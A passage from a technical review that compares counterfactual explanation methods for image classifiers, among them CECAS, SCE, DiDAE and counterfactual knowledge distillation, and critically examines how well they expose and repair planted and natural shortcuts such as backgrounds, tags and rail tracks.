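Oueslati and colleagues then tried to add beards to women's faces with both methods, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The DVCE version changed the classifier's prediction in 74.8 percent of cases and C-VCE in 1.3 percent. They present the low figure as a strength, since C-VCE kept the face as it was instead of drawing an implausible one.

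This is a weakness when explaining the separate classifier. It is reasonable to ask whether that classifier would recognise a beard on a woman, but C-VCE produces almost no pictures that could answer the question. The failure to flip shows that the generator had learned which attributes go together in CelebA. Someone who took it as evidence about the classifier might conclude that beards don't affect its answers for women, when the DVCE version suggests that they do. However, visible artefacts in the DVCE pictures may have caused some of the flips in its higher figure.

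When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to change a face towards "male", it removed make-up but kept long hair, which some men in CelebA have. They attribute such results strictly to correlations in the training data. C-VCE is therefore a plausible way to study the classifier inside the generator, but a poor way to study other classifiers.

### Edits that avoid shortcuts

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a method called CECAS in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*. Like ACE, it begins with an attack through a diffusion filter, but it also tries to hold spurious factors constant. These are features that correlate with the class without determining it, which this report calls shortcuts.

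To find them, Qiao and colleagues take the tested classifier's internal activations and train another network to split them into two independent parts. One part should have as much influence on the label as possible, and the two together should be enough to rebuild the activations. They treat the remaining part as spurious and train a small auxiliary classifier to predict the label from it. The search then minimises

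$$L(F(x'), y') + \alpha\,L_S(z, z'),$$

where $F$ is the filter followed by the tested classifier, $y'$ is the target class, and $z$ and $z'$ are the auxiliary classifier's outputs for the original and edited images. The penalty $L_S$ grows when those outputs differ, so a large $\alpha$ keeps the spurious part nearly fixed.

CECAS does well on the standard scores. For smiles on high-resolution faces, Qiao and colleagues report a flip rate of 97.9 percent and an FID of 3.9, against 77.5 percent and 5.9 for ACE. Jeanneret and colleagues had reported a flip rate of at least 95 percent for ACE, so its results seem to depend heavily on how people run it. Qiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to grade the edits, and it gave CECAS 8.55 out of 10 and ACE 8.19. Part of the grade depended on whether the edited regions were causally relevant to the class, which favors edits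 that fit common sense about smiles, whatever features the classifier uses.

Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, and their results suggest that this one does. As they raised $\alpha$, the flip rate for smiles on CelebA fell steadily, and they conclude that shortcuts had caused many of the flips at low values of $\alpha$. The rate could also have fallen because any additional constraint makes a flip harder to achieve. But if their interpretation is correct, the penalty removes from the edits the features that the classifier depends on.

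Some of ACE's edits from "young" to "old" put dark patches on women's chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age among men. They treat the patches as a defect that CECAS corrects. But if a shadow on the chin makes the classifier more likely to predict "old", even for women, a developer needs to know. The patches might instead come from the diffusion model. Testing the classifier on photographs of women with and without a shadow on the chin could help to show which explanation is right.

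### Whether the readable part is enough

A defender of these methods can answer that an explanation is for people, so it only needs to show what they can understand. People can do little with a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Qiao and colleagues similarly say that changing spurious factors often gives no "meaningful or actionable" explanation. The photographs of frowns and cheekbones support this answer, since ACE's edits led to correct predictions about the classifier even though ACE's filter had blocked most faint patterns.

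I think this is a good defence of using the edits to look for ideas. A developer who discovers that red make-up makes a classifier more confident of a smile has learned something useful, whatever else the classifier uses. But accepting this defence means giving up two claims people often make about counterfactual edits. The first is that the edit shows the smallest change that would alter the answer. The ladybird is a counterexample, because it needed hardly any visible change. The second is that the classifier ignores any feature missing from the edits. Safety checks often depend on the second claim, for instance when someone wants to confirm that a medical classifier does not use a hospital's marks on its X-rays.

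The defence also applies only to patterns that people cannot interpret. A beard, a shadow on the chin and the shape of a traffic sign are all easy to see. Qiao and colleagues give the sign's shape as an example of a spurious factor and call a change to it far less informative than a change to the sign's content. But if a car's classifier uses only the shape to decide whether the car should stop, the shape is the most important thing an explanation could show. Researchers who want the cleaner edits could publish them beside edits made with $\alpha$ set to zero, so that developers can see which visible changes the penalty removes.

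## Edits tested on classifiers with known shortcuts

Nobody knows which features an ordinary classifier uses, so it is hard to tell whether a realistic edit reveals them. Researchers can instead plant a shortcut in the training pictures, confirm that the classifier depends on it, and check whether the edits change the shortcut.

In one such test, the classifier judged pictures by their background. DiME flipped about a third of the classifier's answers but scored zero on a measure of how often the edits changed the background. Two newer methods, SCE and DiDAE, exposed planted shortcuts more reliably, and retraining on their edits made classifiers depend on the shortcuts less. But almost every shortcut in these tests was easy to see, and the researchers knew about it beforehand.

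### Planting a shortcut

The simplest test set, Square, consists of computer-drawn pictures of a small square on a plain background. The classifier has to classify the square as dark or bright, and in the training pictures the background's brightness nearly always matches the square's.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show how to confirm that a classifier relies on a shortcut. They trained a ResNet-18 on 800 pictures in which the brightness of a square and its background agreed 98 percent of the time. It scored 97.5 percent on new pictures with the same correlation, but 51.1 percent when agreeing and conflicting pictures were equally common. They also drew pictures with every combination of square and background brightness, and found that the square's brightness barely affected the classifier's answers.

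Bender and colleagues used Square and several real datasets. For one, they added a copyright-style tag to CelebA faces so that it usually appeared with a smile. For another, they selected tissue samples from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images, so that all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy tissue from another. The hospitals' images differ in colour, so a classifier can classify them correctly by colour alone.

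### How SCE searches for an edit

A classifier's score can fluctuate with small edits even when every edited picture is realistic. Suppose that brightening a background by $x$ changes the score by $x + 0.05\sin(100x)$. The score rises overall, but its slope swings between −4 and 6, so a search that follows the slope will stop at a local optimum.

SCE, or smooth counterfactual explorer, is Bender and colleagues' answer to this problem. In principle it replaces the gradient at a single picture with an average over nearby pictures,

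$$\vec{g} = (\nabla f) * k,$$

where $k$ sets the weights of the average. In the example, averaging over many ripples leaves a slope close to 1. Computing this average directly would take too long, so they train a second network, $\hat f$, to copy the classifier's answers on pictures that they have blended together or perturbed adversarially. This training gives $\hat f$ a smoother score than the original.

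The search follows the gradient of $\hat f$ through a diffusion model and stops when the original classifier's prediction changes. SCE also keeps the edit sparse by repeatedly restoring regions of the original picture, whereas ACE restores them only at the end. A lock stops each new edit from repeating the changes in earlier ones. In an illustration from the paper, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first edit removes the bow tie. The lock keeps the bow tie in place during the second search, which removes only the hat.

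On real faces, SCE found two edits that made a classifier stop predicting "smiling". One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other outlined the face in black but left the smile unchanged. For blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with being male or female.

The smoothed copy has a drawback similar to that of DVCE's robust classifier. Because its training includes adversarial perturbations, $\hat f$ may not respond to faint features that the original classifier uses. Every finished edit must flip the original's prediction, but the search is unlikely to try features that only the original responds to.

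### Whether the edits change the right feature

With a known shortcut, researchers can measure whether the edits point to it. Bender and colleagues call their measure the dominant rate:

$$DR = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the stronger of two conflicting features determines the classifier's prediction, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often successful edits change that feature. If the background determines the prediction in 96 percent of conflicts but only 48 percent of successful edits change it, the dominant rate is 48/96, or 50 percent. The rate exceeds 100 percent when successful edits change the feature more often than it determines the prediction.

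On Square, SCE scored 104 percent, ACE 37, FastDiME (a faster relative of DiME) 7 and DiME 0. DiME's score is the clearest evidence so far that an edit made with a diffusion model can flip a classifier's prediction yet mislead us about the feature the classifier mainly uses. Methods that favour small changes have difficulty altering the background because it fills most of the picture. Bender and colleagues designed Square partly to reveal this bias towards small changes.

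SCE had no advantage over FastDiME in two other tests. On the tissue samples, both scored 65 percent, while ACE scored 13 percent and DiME 2 percent. When a ResNet-18 could use the tag on smiling faces, FastDiME scored 87 percent and SCE 82 percent.

Bender and colleagues also removed parts of SCE one at a time, but only on Square.

| Version of SCE | Answers flipped | Dominant rate | Diversity |
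|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 104% | 96% |
| No smoothing | 2% | 0% | 37% |
| No diffusion model | 49% | 55% | 75% |
| No sparsity | 100% | 26% | 7% |
| No lock | 98% | 91% | 7% |

Diversity compares the changes in two edits of the same picture. It is 0 percent when the changes point in the same direction and 100 percent when they are at right angles. Smoothing mattered most on Square, where the edit has to change a large area by a large amount. It evidently isn't always needed, since ACE and DiME flipped nearly all answers about smiles without it.

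### What the non-adversarial rate measures

Unlike the dominant rate, a second measure called the non-adversarial rate doesn't require knowing what the competing features are. Bender and colleagues train another copy of the classifier, with different starting weights, to reproduce the original's answers. They count how many of the successful edits also change the copy's answer. An edit that exploits an accident of the original's weights should not.

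In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of attempts that flipped the classifier's prediction. The second is the percentage of those successful attempts that also flipped the copy's prediction.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond hair | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
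| Smile with tag, transformer | 59 / 55 | 90 / 16 | 75 / 11 | 67 / 64 |
| Square | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tissue | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

ACE's perfect rate on Square covers only the 3 percent of its attempts that worked. On ordinary smiles, about 97 percent of ACE's attempts flipped both networks' predictions, against 75 percent of SCE's.

When DiME edited the tagged faces, seven out of eight of the edits that flipped the classifier's answer had no effect on a second network trained to give the same answers. Those edits probably depended on details of the first network's weights, so they would mislead a user who took them as a guide to the classifier's general behaviour.

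A high rate is harder to interpret because it measures agreement between two networks. Independently trained networks can share non-robust features, so a faint pattern may fool both while the visible part of the edit has no effect. A failure is also ambiguous. In the pentagon example, a real dependence in one network was absent from another that arranged its classes differently. The same could happen with a copy trained on poisoned pictures of squares. The copy could match the original's answers on 98 percent of them by using the square instead of the background, and an edit that correctly changed the background would then fail to change the copy's answer.

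The measure also favours SCE, because SCE's edits follow the gradient of one copy and must flip the original before Bender and colleagues test them on another copy. The other methods' edits only have to flip the original before this test.

### Repairing a classifier with its own counterfactuals

Another way to judge edits is to see whether they help to correct the classifier. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, does this in four steps:

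1. Generate edits that flip the classifier's answers.
2. Ask a teacher which class each edited picture really belongs to. The teacher can be a person, but most experiments use a classifier trained without the shortcut.
3. Discard an edit if the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Otherwise, add the edited picture to the training set with its original label.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged set.

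Suppose an image shows a dark square on a dark background, and an edit brightens only the background. The classifier now labels the image "bright", but the teacher still labels it "dark". The edited image joins the training set as an example of a dark square on a bright background, a combination that was rare before.

The result is usually given as average group accuracy. With two classes and a shortcut that is either present or absent, there are four groups, and each counts equally however few pictures it contains. The gain is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

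$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{100 - A_{\text{before}}} \times 100,$$

with accuracies $A$ in percent. Bender and colleagues report a gain of 93 percent for SCE on Square, where the best of the other three methods reached 9. On tissue samples the figures were 22 and 16.

### DiDAE edits one direction at a time

SCE takes a long time over each picture and produces edits without labels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, propose a method called DiDAE that starts from a fixed list of possible changes. It uses a foundation model, a large network already trained for general use, to convert a picture into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions in the space of these numbers, each of which should correspond to one visual property. To change property $k$, DiDAE computes

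$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the direction, $c_k$ measures how much of the property the picture has, and $c'_k$ is the new amount. DiDAE sets $c'_k$ to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real pictures. A diffusion model then draws a picture from $z'$, using stored noise from the original picture to preserve its pose and layout.

This needs no gradients. On Square, DiDAE made about 48 edits per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

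To find out which directions a classifier uses, DiDAE approximates the classifier's margin as a weighted sum of the dictionary's measurements. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of candidate directions. For each picture and candidate, DiDAE then checks whether the largest allowed change could flip the sign of the approximate margin. For example, if the margin is 3 and each unit of change lowers it by 0.5, the edit needs six units. If real pictures allow only four, DiDAE skips that edit.

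The method then turns the remaining edits into pictures and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts as a verified flip if the classifier's answer changes and the foundation model confirms that the intended property changed in the intended direction. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" changed the approximation's answer for 309 pictures, but only four of these were verified flips. For a direction representing jets of water, 92 of 444 were verified.

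Verification is safer than trusting the approximation, but it only confirms that one measurement changed. Other properties may have changed too, as they could in StylEx's edits.

### Freight cars on rail tracks

The main example of DiDAE finding a shortcut that nobody had planted comes from a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet. Bender, Kunz and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on features from DINOv3, a large vision network. They used an existing dictionary of 6,144 directions from a different network, CLIP, so neither the dictionary nor the picture generator was made for this classifier.

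Four directions produced verified flips. The first, automatically named "bin", changed the body of the railway car, which is reasonable evidence for the class. The second, rail tracks, produced 40 verified flips. The third was graffiti, which researchers had already reported as a shortcut for freight cars. The direction most active across these pictures, "trains", did not help explain the choice between the two classes.

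The edited pictures also showed that "tracks" was too broad a name for the direction, which represents a view straight down a receding track. The edits often redraw the whole scene and leave no railway car in it, and the classifier labels the empty track a freight car.

The cause of the flip is uncertain because the classifier has only two possible answers. Removing a passenger car removes the evidence for "passenger car", so the classifier might answer "freight car" by default. A useful control would replace the car with an empty field or road. If the classifier still answered "freight car", the tracks would not be needed to explain the flip.

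The study's first author inspected the edits and marked tracks as a shortcut. One round of CFKD then raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 percent. The reported gain of 21.6 percent roughly matches the rounded accuracies, which improved by 0.8 of a possible 3.6 points, or 22 percent.

The gain makes a very small change look large. Before the repair, the classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. If the average is based on these pictures, correcting the one freight car would raise it by 0.9 points, and correcting the one passenger car would raise it by 1.5. The improvement is therefore smaller than the effect of one picture in either group. It is compatible with a successful repair but far too small to establish one. The low error rates also suggest that tracks seldom determine the classifier's answer when a railway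 car is visible.

### How DiDAE compares with SCE

Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared DiDAE with SCE and the earlier methods on three planted shortcuts. In the blond-hair training pictures, hair colour corresponded to being male or female in 98 percent of cases. The first number in each cell is the percentage of pictures where an edit flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a copy of it, and the second is the gain from CFKD.

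| Method | Square | Blond hair | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 8 / 69 | 20 / 16 | 50 / −4 |
| ACE | 1 / 39 | 25 / 7 | 19 / 7 |
| FastDiME | 7 / 66 | 8 / 13 | 35 / 15 |
| SCE | 92 / 91 | 97 / 23 | 43 / 22 |
| DiDAE | 82 / 77 | 59 / 36 | 58 / 35 |

SCE was clearly better on Square. DiDAE had the higher gain on the other two, but these comparisons use a single run of SCE, and DiDAE's gain on tissue varied by about ten points between runs.

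On blond hair, SCE's edits flipped both networks far more often than DiDAE's but led to a smaller gain. Bender, Kunz and colleagues checked a random sample of SCE's edits and found that many of them covered faces with masks and textures that real faces don't have. They conclude that the non-adversarial rate cannot detect an unnatural pattern that fools both networks. Two of them helped introduce this measure, which makes their criticism of it somewhat more credible.

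DiDAE flips fewer answers partly because it changes one property at a time. If a classifier uses both hair colour and signs of being male, changing the hair leaves the other cue in place, and the answer may stay the same. That result is accurate information about the classifier, but it lowers DiDAE's flip rate.

DiDAE also works less well on more varied photographs. In the ImageNet tests, far fewer of the predicted flips still occurred once the generator had produced the image. Some directions that produced verified flips had names too vague to act on.

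The benchmark also casts doubt on the size of SCE's original lead. DiME's gain on Square rose from 9 percent in the earlier study to 69 percent in the newer one, and FastDiME's rose from −3 percent to 66 percent. This may be partly because the earlier study fine-tuned a pretrained classifier, while the newer one trained a classifier from scratch. The ranking of these methods depends heavily on the experimental set-up.

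### Comparison with other repairs

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to make a classifier depend less on a shortcut. They used SCE to generate the edits. Group DRO retrains the classifier with extra weight on the groups it does worst on. DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut and removes it, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to that direction.

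These four methods need labels marking which pictures contain the shortcut. The next table shows their average group accuracies, in percent, when those labels are correct. In the balanced versions, the shortcut indicated the right class in 98 percent of the training pictures from each class. In the one-sided version, it did so for only one class.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
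|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, balanced | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile with watermark, balanced | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, balanced | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue, balanced | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

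CFKD had the best average in six of the nine cases tested, including three not shown here. But it did not help on the one-sided tissue set, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42 to 36 percent.

The conditions were particularly hard for the other methods. The rarest groups had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures each, so the researchers had little data for choosing settings. DFR normally uses separate pictures for retraining, but here it had to reuse the original ones. CFKD did not need shortcut labels, but its teacher was trained on balanced data, which supplied much of the same information. Bender helped develop both SCE and CFKD, so the study is not an independent check on them.

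The follicle pictures are the only set in this comparison with a natural shortcut left at its original strength. The classifier should judge a follicle's maturity by its layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be larger, so it can rely on size instead. CFKD beat DFR by 1.2 points, but the rarest group probably has only about a dozen test pictures, so one picture could change the average by around two points.

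Delzer and Bender also tested a way of finding the shortcut without labels. It makes a heat map of the regions that influenced each answer and groups similar maps. In principle, one group might contain pictures that the model classified using the watermark, and another those it classified using the mouth. The method failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine datasets. Some of the successes required extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated them. CFKD had no equivalent test, because its automatic teacher only had to classify pictures and nobody had to discover the shortcut by looking at the edits.

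### What a successful repair proves

If a repair raises accuracy on pictures where the shortcut misleads, the classifier probably depends on the shortcut less, but the edits may still have explained the classifier poorly. On Square, DiME flipped both networks' predictions for only 8 percent of the pictures but still achieved a gain of 69 percent. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable edits may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset.

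They nevertheless treat the gain as the most reliable measure because, they argue, an edit with no meaningful change teaches the classifier nothing. That claim is too strong. If an edit adds only a faint adversarial pattern, the teacher will judge that the class has not changed, and the picture will join the training set with its original label. Robust training works similarly, and it can substantially change the features a classifier uses. So CFKD might improve a classifier with edits that no person could interpret. It is unknown how much of DiME's gain on Square came from such edits.

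To test whether CFKD's gain depends on accurate explanations, researchers could compare it with a version that changes the known shortcut in randomly chosen pictures, without using the classifier to guide the edits. If this version worked equally well, the gain would show that more varied training pictures help, not that the edits explain the classifier accurately.

DiDAE's result for blond hair is already close to that comparison. The dictionary in that test contained only two directions, one for blond hair and one for being male, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues had fitted to labelled pictures. Every edit therefore had to follow either the correct feature or the planted shortcut. The 36 percent gain shows that such edits are useful for retraining, but the method did not have to discover either feature.

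Repair can also be too narrow. As an alternative to CFKD, Bender, Kunz and colleagues removed the direction for the shortcut from the foundation model's output and retrained a linear classifier on what was left. On blond hair, the gain was 23 percent, compared with 71 percent for CFKD on the same kind of classifier. They think the foundation model spreads a concept over several directions, so a classifier can still use the others after one is removed. A single edit direction may likewise show only part of what a classifier uses.

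### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The fireboat test shows why success with a planted shortcut may not carry over to an unknown one. Bender, Kunz and colleagues made water jets a shortcut by keeping only the training pictures of fireboats that activated the dictionary's water-jet direction and only those of lifeboats that did not. DiDAE ranked that direction first, and CFKD raised average group accuracy from 95.5 to 98.1 percent. Most of the improvement was on pictures without a jet, as expected if the classifier had relied on jets. But the researchers had used the dictionary to define the shortcut, so the dictionary was certain to contain it.

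The rail tracks are better evidence that DiDAE can find something unexpected, because nobody planted them and the dictionary came from elsewhere. Even so, the discovery required that the dictionary have a suitable direction, that the generator be able to draw it, and that a person recognise that a view down a track is not part of what makes a railway car a freight car. The method would miss a shortcut that fails any of these conditions. A subtle sign in a medical scan could easily fail the last one, because a person may not know whether it is a symptom or an effect of the equipment.

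None of the three studies tested a shortcut too faint for people to see, although they could have planted one the same way. For example, researchers could add a weak, fixed pattern to 98 percent of the pictures in one class and confirm on balanced pictures that the classifier depends on it. The diffusion models in ACE and SCE would tend to erase the pattern from their edits, and a dictionary made for visible concepts might have no direction for it.
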